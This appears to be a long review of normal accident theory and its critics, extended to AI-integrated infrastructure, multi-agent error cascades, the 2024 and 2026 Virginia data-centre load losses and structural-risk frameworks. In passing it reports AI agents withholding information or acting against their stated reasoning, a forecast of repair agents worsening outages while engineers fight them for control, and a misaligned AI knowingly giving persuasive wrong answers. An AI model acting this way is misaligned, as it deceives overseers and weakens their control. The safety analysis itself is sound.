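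Hopkins's objection is reasonable, and it matters for the meaning of "structure". Perrow originally explained accidents by system architecture, but Sagan added group interests, which belong to social structure. A writer who now cites normal accident theory may have either cause in mind.

### Few cases and vague terms

Hopkins also complained that the theory covers a very small category of accidents, has ill-defined concepts, is wrong in some crucial respects and offers little to policymakers. Two years later, *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins 2001) asked whether even the theory's founding case qualifies.

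Perrow conceded that the category of system accidents is small, and called component failure accidents "vastly more frequent". SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review from a Norwegian research institute, finds it hard to call the rail disaster at Åsta in Norway a system accident. Coupling was tight because trains cannot swerve and the traffic controllers had no effective way to reach the crews. But anyone who knows how the switches stand can predict where a train will go, and people had warned that this kind of accident might happen. The review still considers the theory useful for railways, because Perrow's argument that tight coupling requires central control applies to linear systems too.

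A gas blow-out at the Snorre A offshore platform fits the theory better. The staff who planned the work on one of its wells had not considered it particularly complex. Once the crew lost control of the well, they had to infer its state from vague signs until somebody saw gas coming up through the sea. They needed drilling mud to control the well, but a ship delivering it might have ignited the gas, and the main power for pumping it was off to avoid a spark.

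SINTEF concluded that complexity and coupling can rise during an emergency. Weick had argued the same about the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife, where a crowded airport, poor visibility and errors in radio communication made the system steadily harder to control. A system's normal position on Perrow's chart may therefore be a poor predictor of its position in a crisis.

The vagueness is a more serious problem than the small number of cases. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex and tightly coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If he did, the chart fits those accidents because he based it on them.

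Leveson and colleagues argued that Perrow's chart fits the accident record badly. Commercial aircraft sit in its most dangerous quarter but have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, which Perrow placed lower, has a deadly history. They also cited chemical plants as evidence against him, calling them dangerous "manufacturing", but his chart puts those plants in the most dangerous quarter. Total accident rates are also the wrong test, because most mining accidents are component failure accidents, and Perrow did not claim that complexity and coupling predict those.

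Their better objection is that Perrow rated whole industries, although engineers decide how tightly to couple each plant. Perrow himself reported that Canada's CANDU reactors were said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones, though far less efficient. Leveson and colleagues added that complexity and coupling relate to how likely an accident is, not to what the system could release. A bakery may have complex interactions, but an accident there won't poison a town, so a fair comparison needs systems with similar hazards.

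Perrow argued that catastrophes are rare because they require several conditions to coincide. A gas leak kills thousands only if the wind and time of day are unfavorable, people get no warning and many of them are nearby. After the disaster at Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad if the other conditions had been present. This explanation is plausible, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because a record with few catastrophes is then only weak evidence against it.

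*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* identifies two assumptions that may make the theory impossible to refute. The first is that a normal accident may still happen however long a system has gone without one. The second is that an analyst can draw the system's boundary so that a given event does or does not count as a normal accident. In a power grid with several owners, for example, a surge caused by a neighbouring company is an outside disturbance if the boundary encloses one company's controller, but an interaction between parts if it encloses the region.

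### Accidents in which every part works

Perrow defined a system accident as an interaction of failures, but Leveson and colleagues showed that an accident can happen without any failure. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement made the sensors send brief false signals. Although engineers knew that such noise was normal, the software's designers had been told that these signals meant touchdown, so the program shut off the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, the software and the engines all did what their specifications required, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

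Leveson and colleagues separate reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that is never built is safe but produces nothing. Making each component more reliable may therefore leave the system just as dangerous.

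People's decisions can combine in the same way. In the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, separate groups decided on the ship's design, the harbour's design, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. No group knew how its choices would interact with the others', and each choice could look correct to the people who made it.

Backups also help less when failures are not independent. Suppose a controller fails on 1 day in 100 and an identical one stands by. If the two fail independently, both will be down on 1 day in 10,000. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same programming error, both will be down on about 1 day in 900. On the space shuttle *Challenger*, the failure of one rubber seal led to the failure of its backup, and managers had launched in the cold partly because they trusted the backup.

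Perrow drew a pessimistic lesson from cases like this because safety devices add complexity. Leveson and colleagues replied that backups are among the least effective and most expensive safety measures. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that do not need to interact, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong wire. Many of these measures simplify the system, which weakens Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable. However, simpler designs are often less efficient, and somebody has to be willing to accept that loss.

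Leveson's own method, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts write down conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then ask which person, machine or institution enforces each condition, and whether that controller's picture of the system matches its real state. In the Mars lander's software, a stored value wrongly indicated that the craft had landed, and a manager with a false report is in much the same position. Where two controllers share a process, each may leave a necessary action to the other, or their actions may conflict. Automated systems with different owners can have both problems.

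STAMP also models the two meanings of "structure" separately. One model maps who controls what, and another traces the pressures that weaken those controls over time. When Leveson and colleagues applied STAMP to NASA's plans for returning to the moon, they found that rushing development would shorten the schedule by less than 2% and greatly harm safety. This result comes from the inventors' own model, so it shows that engineers can use the method on a large programme, but not that using it reduces accidents.

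### The refinery tests

In the footnote where he admitted possible circularity, Perrow also called for tests on new systems with more rigorous concepts. Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University took up the task in the oil and chemical industries, where the hazards are roughly alike. His *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) describes a statistical test and notes that there had been few others since 1984. Perrow wrote that earlier work by Wolf and Eli Berniker had measured complexity and coupling effectively, and that it supported and even extended his theory.

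A companion study with clearer numbers, Wolf's *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), compared 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf used the resources available to each refinery as an organisational factor linked to coupling, and measured reliability by counting accidental releases of hazardous substances. The two were related at a significance level of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a relationship in about one in a hundred samples. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process.

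"Validated" is too strong for Wolf's refinery findings. A release can come from a single corroded pipe, which Perrow would call a component failure or only an incident. A refinery short of money may also neglect maintenance and so have more ordinary failures, whatever its coupling. The significance level does not show how large the effect is. Wolf's best contribution is the link between money and slack, because it suggests that incentives can help determine how tightly a plant is coupled.

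### Software in military accidents

Perrow's theory and its rival both concentrate on what happens once a system is in use. In *Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined an earlier stage, when the US military buys its software. Contractors typically follow a "waterfall" process, in which they fix the requirements, then design, build and test in sequence. Soldiers and sailors try the product near the end, when changing its basic design is slow and expensive. Ding argued that this leaves known dangers in place.

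One of his examples is the failure of a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, when an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's computer used a missile's speed and the time of its last radar sighting to predict where it would appear next. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), the computer lost a little precision when it converted its clock reading, and the error grew the longer the computer ran.

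| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the radar would look in the wrong place, and the battery had been running for over 100 hours. On 11 February the Army had received Israeli data showing the problem, and on 16 February it released corrected software. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Turning the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

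Ding concluded that the accident was not "normal", because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. Army officials blamed wartime transport for the delay, while Ding attributed it to priorities, since the specialists doubted that anyone would run a battery for so long. The case also shows that Perrow's definition is incomplete, because it doesn't specify who must have failed to anticipate the accident. The project office in Alabama knew about the error but had not worked out when it would become fatal, and the crew had only the vague warning.

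In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriots were involved in three "friendly fire" incidents out of 12 engagements. One of these incidents is closer to the kind of accident Perrow's theory describes. Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, which contributed to the downing of a US Navy jet. Ding thought this would have been difficult to discover during development. But training exercises had already revealed that the Patriot had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and nobody had fixed the problem.

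His account of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, focuses on a missing display. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in Vietnam on ships with similar systems, had urged the contractor to display the rate at which an aircraft's altitude was changing, without success. Perrow's definition fits this disaster awkwardly, because he defined accidents by damage to the system and nothing on the ship broke. Whether it was an accident in his sense depends on whether the "system" includes the airliner.

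The 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors, is a problem for high reliability theory. The destroyer's commander did not understand some of the automated navigation functions and often ran the system in backup mode, which removed some safeguards. In this case, the freedom to work around the normal procedure increased the danger.

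For contrast, Ding described the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where Air Force programmers repaired overloaded flight-planning software within 12 hours with advice from its users. He acknowledged that this was a single mission. All four of his cases are American, each accident had several causes, and he had no count of the waterfall projects that ended without an accident. The study gives good reason to examine procurement, but it cannot show how much procurement adds to the risk.

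Ding also traced the waterfall process to incentives. Large contractors know it well and might lose business to newcomers if a more flexible process replaced it. Their interests can therefore help produce the complex, tightly coupled software whose failures Perrow would attribute to its architecture.

### Carrying the theory over to software

Perrow's terms remain useful for software. Programs interact through connections that no operator can see, and they can act faster than a person can intervene. But an engineer applying the theory has to examine a particular design, because two programs that do the same job may differ greatly in their hidden connections and slack. An update can also change both overnight, whereas a refinery's owners could rarely change their pipes that quickly.

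The theory supplies no accident rate, and an analyst cannot derive one for an automated grid from Sagan's near misses or Wolf's chemical releases. Calling such a grid prone to normal accidents describes its layout. Estimating how often it will fail requires operating records from comparable grids, with ordinary component failures counted separately.

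## The case for treating failures of AI-integrated infrastructure as accidents

Nobody can yet say how often infrastructure that relies on AI will fail, but engineers can usually work out how a particular failure spread. The accident view builds on this. If a power grid or a cloud service goes down because automated systems reacted to each other, nobody wanted the outage, and it spread through connections that engineers can change. Investigators can reconstruct the sequence, find the connection that carried the failure from one part to the next, and ask what would have stopped it there, without first settling why each company bought its equipment.

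One can hold this view without accepting Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable, but it requires a broader definition of an accident than that of Amodei and colleagues, who judged a single system by what its designer wanted. Google DeepMind's scheme classes harm from the combined behaviour of several systems as structural risk. Defenders of the accident view treat the combination as one system and call its behaviour an accident, much as Leveson and colleagues did with the Mars Polar Lander.

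### Perrow's theory applied to AI, 2018 to 2023

Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. One reason he gave is that AI systems are opaque. Software contains bugs (he cited estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code), and engineers cannot formally prove how a trained neural network will behave or test it in every situation. Operators may not know what a near miss would look like, and so miss the warnings that other industries learn from. AI systems also act fast and often connect to many others, so a human supervisor has little time to stop an error.

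Besides opacity and speed, which are features of system architecture, Maas named causes that lie in social structure. Staff with a deadline may find it inconvenient to report a small anomaly, and companies may keep quiet about an incident for fear of revealing how their AI works. Rivals racing to deploy may cut back on safety even when nominally committed to it. At the extreme, he feared a "flash war" in which competing military systems escalate before anyone can intervene.

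Maas's account, one of the earliest to treat AI failures as accidents, already drew on both meanings of "structure". He thought that AI's technical properties make it prone to normal accidents and that incentives make the problem worse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises his argument without this distinction, listing race dynamics alongside complexity and interaction speed as reasons why AI is prone to such accidents.

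Maas also allowed for exceptions. When a court uses an algorithm's recommendation, people carry out the decision slowly enough to catch some errors. In healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure, everyone involved has an interest in safe operation, which may encourage them to share what they learn. The second exception favours the accident view, because engineers can proceed with a repair if nobody gains by resisting it.

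*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) explains how automation tightens coupling by taking away the time, visibility and opportunity people need to deal with something unexpected. It mentions eight F-22 fighter jets that lost navigation and some communications in 2007, when a software fault occurred as they crossed the international date line. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich drew on Perrow's rivals instead, arguing in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as a high reliability organisation.

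Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, combined the two theories. They proposed examining a system's properties before it fails, which they thought more useful than looking for a root cause afterwards. One of their examples is the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which kept adjusting their model of a plant from its signals. While the plant ran steadily, the signals carried too little information and the model drifted, until the plant suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied enough information to correct the model, and the plant became stable again. Designers could not have predicted this, because it happened only when the controller was running a real plant.

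Williams and Yampolskiy also reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found malicious intent in only 8. Reported incidents are not a random sample, so the count is weak evidence about how common accidents are. In one of the 8, bots editing Wikipedia kept making competing changes, each on behalf of its own creator. Neither "malice" nor "accident" describes this well, since each bot did what its creator wanted.

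*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) added two properties to Perrow's complexity and coupling. The first is availability. Few people can build a nuclear reactor, but anyone with basic programming skills can use an AI model, so failures can start almost anywhere. The second is incompleteness. Engineers expect a power station to work whenever conditions are normal, whereas AI developers accept a model once it reaches a certain score on a test, and it may do much worse on unfamiliar data. Bianchi and colleagues asked whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80% of the time.

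Bianchi and colleagues' evidence fits Perrow's theory less well than their argument does. They cited an automated system in India that denied food rations to a man who then starved, but this was one system's bad decision, not an interaction between several. They also wrote that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow did not count it as a normal accident, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes. They conceded that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, because few systems joined them together, but they expected this to change.

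### Errors that pass between AI agents

Many companies now use AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and repeats. The Australian telecoms company Telstra has run a trial of agents that detect unplanned outages and move critical network applications to healthy hardware.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, describes how errors cascade between AI agents. One agent produces a wrong output, the next accepts it as valid, and the consequences often grow with each step. This is more likely when the agents pass each other free-form text, when they share an underlying model, or when none of them checks the final result against the original task.

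In one example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary that leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually correct, and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues would make the chatbot fill in a form, so that an empty airport field would stop the booking until somebody supplied the airport. This repair changes only the connection between the two agents.

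Reid and colleagues summarise experiments that suggest how often errors survive. Barrak tested a pipeline of three language-model agents: a planner, an executor to carry out the plan and a critic to review the work. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents, including the critic, corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Cemri and colleagues traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination, in which agents withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, drifted from the task or acted against their own stated reasoning. The other two thirds had different causes, so better coordination alone would not have made those systems reliable.

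A small calculation, not Barrak's, shows how much the connections can matter. Five agents work in a chain. Each has a probability *e* of spoiling work that was sound when it arrived, and a probability *r* of repairing work that was already spoiled. If *x* is the chance that the work is wrong after one agent, the chance that it is wrong after the next is

(1 − *r*) × *x* + *e* × (1 − *x*).

If *e* is 5% and *r* is 10%, the chance of a wrong result grows from 5% after the first agent to 19% after the fifth.

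| Change to the chain | *e* | *r* | Chance that the final result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| Each agent makes half as many errors | 2.5% | 10% | 10% |
| A check at each handoff catches most errors | 5% | 80% | 6% |

Checking the handoffs helps more here than halving every agent's error rate. But an 80% repair rate is optimistic, and a checker built on the same model as the agents may miss the same mistakes.

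*Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy) similarly concludes that most AI safety research tries to improve a component, for instance by training a model to behave better or filtering its output, and pays too little attention to designs that remove a hazard altogether.

*Unsafe at any AUC* also disputes part of the accident view, calling it a common misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island and Bhopal were freak accidents arising from unforeseeable interactions. People knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. If that is the usual pattern, engineers who discover a dangerous connection have solved only part of the problem.

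Hidden connections are especially dangerous when the automation also handles repairs. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software outages, considers a proposal to have AI agents respond first when an online service fails, with people stepping in only if the agents cannot cope. He expects the agents to fix many problems, but worries that when they meet a rare fault they cannot fix, they may make it worse before anyone calls a person. Engineers would then have to understand the original fault, the agents' changes and whatever the agents are still doing, and he can imagine them fighting the agents for control. This is a forecast rather than a record of an outage, but the engineers would be in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island.

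### The 2024 load loss in Northern Virginia

A July 2024 incident involving a power line in Northern Virginia is a real case of automated systems with different owners reacting to each other. The area has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, and each site uses batteries and generators to protect its computers from faults on the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated the incident and described the sequence of events in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025.

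At about 7 p.m. on 10 July, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. The line's protection cut off the power and then tried to restore it, as such equipment normally does, because many faults clear on their own. It made three attempts, staggered between the two ends of the line. The result was six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. During each one, the voltage nearby fell to 25–40% of normal.

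The data centres switched to their backup supplies. Many of these supplies return a site to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some sites also had a control scheme that counts voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, moves the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours, out of a total loss of roughly 1,500 MW. This left the grid with too much power. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and the voltage reached 7% above normal before operators brought it down.

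The arrester malfunctioned, but NERC reported no malfunction in the equipment that turned one broken part into a regional disturbance. The line's protection detected and cleared all six faults properly. The data centres' own controls, not the utility's equipment, disconnected them to avoid an outage. NERC attributed most of the loss to the interaction between the line's repeated attempts to restore power and the scheme that counted dips. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, an August 2026 commentary in POWER Magazine, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, wrote that no individual setting was wrong, but the owners had never coordinated the two schemes.

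Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reported that 60 data centres had dropped off the grid at once and that blackouts might have followed if operators had done nothing. But the danger is easy to exaggerate. NERC's review found that the frequency did not rise enough to cause concern and that the voltage did not reach a level that threatened reliability. Perrow would have called the event an incident, not an accident, and because it began with a single failure, it does not meet his definition of a system accident. It is closer to the accidents without component failures that Leveson and colleagues described. The case shows how simple automatic controls can interact, but because no AI system made any of the decisions, it only suggests what more complicated controls might do.

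It happened again on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM, the regional grid operator, and Dominion, the local utility. A conductor had pulled free of its fitting, apparently because of incorrectly tightened bolts. Once again the line's protection worked as designed. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power, and the loss of demand raised the voltage. About a minute later the high voltage caused others, drawing 1,099 MW, to leave the grid as well. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those preliminary figures, and called it the largest such event it had experienced.

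The 2026 event was therefore a cascade, in which the first group's departure caused the second's. But in one respect it was less like a normal accident than the 2024 event, because NERC had by then warned of sudden losses on this scale and explained much of the mechanism. On Perrow's definition, once people understand an interaction, its next occurrence may no longer count as a system accident, even if the equipment hasn't changed. The accident view is strongest when such knowledge leads to repairs, but the 2026 event in Virginia happened 18 months after the knowledge became public.

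### Remedies and their costs

Engineers have suggested similar remedies for power systems and for AI agents.

| Remedy | On the power grid | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | Data centres stay connected through short dips | Operators can cancel an action or return to a saved state |
| Modularity | Devices nearest a fault act first, while the others wait | Agents hand over work in a fixed format, with a check at each step |
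| Slower automation | Sites reconnect gradually, at an agreed rate | A person confirms an action before the system carries it out |
| Limits on connection | Sites supply tested models of their behaviour before they connect | Companies use a fixed sequence of steps where a task doesn't need an agent |

Maas thought AI might be easier to redesign than a nuclear plant because people can configure it in many ways. In proposals he called largely speculative, he recommended reducing coupling or opacity wherever possible, restricting a system's speed or autonomy outside the setting its makers intended, and using varied designs so that one fault does not affect every system.

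In Virginia, batteries and generators gave each data centre time to deal with a fault, but the grid had to absorb the sudden loss of demand when the data centres switched to them. Slack that looks like a sound remedy within one building can therefore leave less for everyone else and make the larger system less stable, so engineers have to decide which system they are protecting.

Savalia acknowledged that staying connected would burden data centres, which would have to let a disturbance reach further into the building, share their protection settings and carry out demanding tests. Some changes would take years, and some existing sites can't make them at all. He still urged the industry to coordinate its settings with the utilities and to stop using the counting schemes that keep a site off the grid for hours. His admission that the settings need to change is more persuasive because he is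 an engineer in the industry that would have to pay for the changes.

Adding a human decision to slow automation down helps only if the person has enough time and information to make it. Bianchi and colleagues suggested a confirmation screen between a self-driving car and the language model that gives it instructions. Maas warned that people tend to approve automated requests out of habit, and that a human supervisor may serve mainly to take the blame. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC*, prosecutors charged the safety driver of an Uber test car with negligent homicide after the car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her in 2018.

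Extra monitoring has a similar weakness. Williams and Yampolskiy pointed out that an AI system is easier to repair if it reports only that something has gone wrong than if it gives a misleading explanation. They compared such explanations to two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island, whose conflicting readings added to the confusion.

### Who could redesign the whole system?

All these remedies require authority over both ends of a connection. An engineer at one company can put a form between its chatbot and its booking agent in an afternoon. If the booking agent belongs to an airline, the company has to persuade the airline first. Reid and colleagues organise their framework around this difference. A single organisation can impose a control on all its own agents, but organisations that share a platform depend on agreed rules, and on the open internet there is no central authority to set them.

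Data centres in Virginia had no common owner, and PJM noted in August 2026 that they were not subject to NERC's reliability standards. Their owners also had little reason to change the settings voluntarily. As Savalia explained, switching to battery power costs a site nothing, while a rack of servers that loses power costs it a great deal. A site that stays connected takes on the risk, while everyone on the grid benefits. Maas expected a shared interest in safety to help in critical infrastructure. Here everyone wanted a stable grid, but each owner had a stronger reason to protect its own building.

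Defenders of the accident view can reply that a system does not need a single owner if somebody controls the terms of connection. In Texas, rules requiring large electricity users to stay connected through brief dips took effect on 1 August 2026. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission in the United States, had ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for data centres by the end of the year. But PJM expected those standards to leave out minimum requirements for staying connected, which were due in 2027. PJM (2026) filed its own proposal with the commission on 16 November, and Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported that NERC had also submitted one that month.

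The redesign is possible, but getting this far has taken more than two years and the authority of regulators, and engineering was not the main obstacle. The grid also had an advantage that many AI systems lack, because PJM monitors the whole region and can ask for conditions on who connects to it. No operator can do either when agents from different companies interact on the open internet.

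## The case for treating automated interdependence as structural risk

Virginia's second load loss is the best evidence for the structural view. Engineers understood how the 2024 event had spread and knew how to prevent another, yet a larger one followed two years later. On this view, such a repeat is to be expected when automated systems with many owners react to each other.

### Many owners and no one in charge

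When automated systems with different owners depend on one another, no owner controls the whole network, and few can see much of it. Each owner gains by letting its own system respond faster and rely more on the others, because it keeps all the savings and bears only part of the added risk. An owner that holds back gives up the savings and barely reduces the risk, so only a rule that binds all the owners can change the result.

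In a hypothetical example, ten companies run automated systems that depend on each other. Each has a buffer, such as spare capacity and a person who checks incoming instructions. A company that removes its buffer saves 6 units of money a year, but it also makes shared outages more likely, which costs each of the ten companies an average of 1 unit a year.

| Companies without a buffer | Yearly result for a company without one | Yearly result for a company that keeps one |
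|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +5 | −1 |
| 5 | +1 | −5 |
| 9 | −3 | −9 |
| 10 | −4 | – |

Each company is better off by 5 without its buffer, whatever the others do. All ten therefore remove their buffers and lose 4 a year each, although they would lose nothing if all kept them. A company that restores its buffer alone loses 9 instead of 4 and cuts everyone's outage losses by only a tenth.

The result depends on the numbers and on who owns the systems. If removing a buffer saved less than 1, no company would do it. If one company owned all ten systems, it would compare a saving of 6 with a total loss of 10 and keep every buffer, even though the systems and their connections had not changed.

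*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives some support to the assumption that owners gain from automation that reacts to other automation. Hammond and colleagues expected AI agents that act on their own and adapt to have a competitive advantage over systems that don't adapt or that keep a person in the loop. As companies deploy such agents more widely, the agents will interact more. Hammond and colleagues expected the agents to spread from financial trading and military advice to energy management and transport networks. They also acknowledged that groups of advanced agents were still rare, and that many existing ones worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses.

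The number of AI agents and their autonomy have since risen sharply, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). But this growth doesn't show how far agents with different owners depend on each other.

The Singapore Consensus also supports the claim that no one is in charge. Its companion report on AI agents says that dealing with failures that compound across many deployments will require "system-level interventions that no single party can implement alone". This is true of failures between companies but not of failures within one, since a single company can carry out several of the measures the report describes. Anthropic limits how far its agents can delegate work to other agents and how many can run at once, and Tencent Cloud runs each agent on its own operating-system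 kernel so that one agent's failure cannot bring down the others.

The measures that need several parties include system-wide safety controls and tests across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. The companion report cites Hammond and colleagues, who point out that companies may be reluctant, for commercial reasons, to test their proprietary agents together. Companies don't control each other's agents, and in some cases they also lack a reason to cooperate.

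### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most exact definition of structural risk that includes AI systems. They sorted risks by the remedy each needs, reasoning that a malicious user, for example, calls for different defences from a malicious AI.

| Area | Main driver | Example | Treatment in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses AI to attack infrastructure | A main focus |
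| Misalignment | The AI is an adversary | An AI gives persuasive answers that it knows are wrong | A main focus |
| Mistakes | The real world is complex | An AI overloads a transmission line that needs maintenance | Out of scope, because standard safety engineering should make severe harm unlikely |
| Structural risks | Incentives, culture and the like | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities | Out of scope, because each risk often needs its own approach and new norms or institutions |

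Shah and colleagues at DeepMind defined structural risks as "harms arising from multi-agent dynamics involving multiple people, organizations, or AI systems". They also required that nobody could have prevented the harm simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (whether it pursues what its developer intends) or one system's safety controls. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked only whether a change in one agent's behaviour would reduce the risk, and their examples concerned people, companies and states. DeepMind's definition also covers dynamics among machines, even if no person involved faced a bad choice, so it best fits the view that automated interdependence is a structural risk.

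The transmission line, however, is an example of a mistake, which is sensible because a single AI lacked one fact about one line. Shah and colleagues would deal with mistakes by making AI systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, deploying them in stages, and using a "shield", which checks that an action is safe before the system carries it out.

### Two grid operators, two AIs

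The classification is less clear if two AIs overload each other's power lines. Suppose two neighbouring companies, North and South, each own one of two parallel lines into a city. The city draws 1,000 megawatts (MW), split evenly between the lines, and each line can safely carry 600 MW. Each company has an AI that controls the flow on its line.

North's AI detects slight overheating and pushes 150 MW off its line. Electricity uses whatever paths are open, so the 150 MW moves to South's line, which now carries 650 MW. South's AI detects an overload and pushes 300 MW away to be safe. North's line now carries 650 MW, and its AI does the same. After a minute of this, protective equipment disconnects one line. The other has to carry all 1,000 MW and fails, and the city loses power.

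Like the AI in DeepMind's example, each AI has overloaded a line without knowing that it would. But Shah and colleagues limited mistakes to sequences of outputs short enough that the surrounding social and technical context stays roughly constant. Here, much of each AI's context is the other AI, which changes that context at every step.

The outage does not fit their longer account of structural risks either. There they wrote that the cause of a structural risk builds up slowly enough to leave, at least in principle, "plenty of time to counteract it", but a cascade that lasts a minute does not leave that much time. Their examples of structural risks are mostly slow and social, such as AI companions that draw people away from real relationships, or a society that relies on one AI assistant for its moral decisions.

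Even the shorter definition may exclude this outage, because one change to one system's safety controls would have prevented it. If North's AI could move only 50 MW at a time, its first action would have left 450 MW on its own line and 550 MW on South's, both within the limit. But if each line had been carrying 590 MW, the same 50 MW would have overloaded South's line. Whether DeepMind's definition covers the outage can therefore depend on how much spare capacity the lines have, which is a matter of system architecture and not of anybody's incentives.

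A defender of the structural view can reply that the minute of failure came at the end of a longer process. The two companies may have spent years installing controllers without telling each other how they were set, which left plenty of time to counteract the problem. Shah and colleagues allow for this reply, because they say that their risk areas overlap and that a mixed case should get remedies from each.

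This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. The outage is now a mistake, or close to one, and the structural part is the long failure to coordinate before it. The paper also offers little for such a mixture, because it leaves both areas out of scope. A shield that checked only the owner's line wouldn't help, since every action in the example made that line safer at the time.

### When complexity replaces incentives

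Other authors avoid the problem of time scale by defining structural risk through the theory of complex systems. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, a paper he revised in 2025, defined structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, including chains of events, incentive structures and imbalances of power. He sorted them into three categories, two of which resemble a framing by Sam Clarke of the Centre for the Governance of AI:

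- **Antecedent structural causes**, in which a social condition comes before the harm from AI. For example, competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly.
- **Antecedent AI system causes**, in which the technology comes first and changes society. Kilian's example is the widely held belief that the algorithms that select social-media content have driven political polarisation.
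- **Deleterious feedback loops**, in which the two reinforce each other. Companies race to deploy AI, governments invest more for reasons of national security, and the investment speeds up the companies' race.

So far this account concerns social structure, and Kilian names trust, power and incentives as the main drivers. But he also writes that "interdependencies, nonlinearities, and cascading effects" characterise structural risks. These terms could also describe the tanker accident in which cargo leaked through the pump room into the engine room. In a nonlinear system, a small change can have a disproportionately large effect, as in the toy cascade near its threshold, even though its parts had no incentives.

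The change of vocabulary affects Kilian's remedies. He cites the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when the US stock market fell by more than a thousand points in minutes, partly because of misinterpreted signals from trading algorithms, as a reminder of how quickly isolated failures can spread. He recommends redundancies, backstops, and devices such as kill switches to stop an automated agent. These are sensible ways to add slack. An analysis of incentives would also examine what trading firms gain by using fast algorithms, and whether any firm could slow down alone without losing out to competitors.

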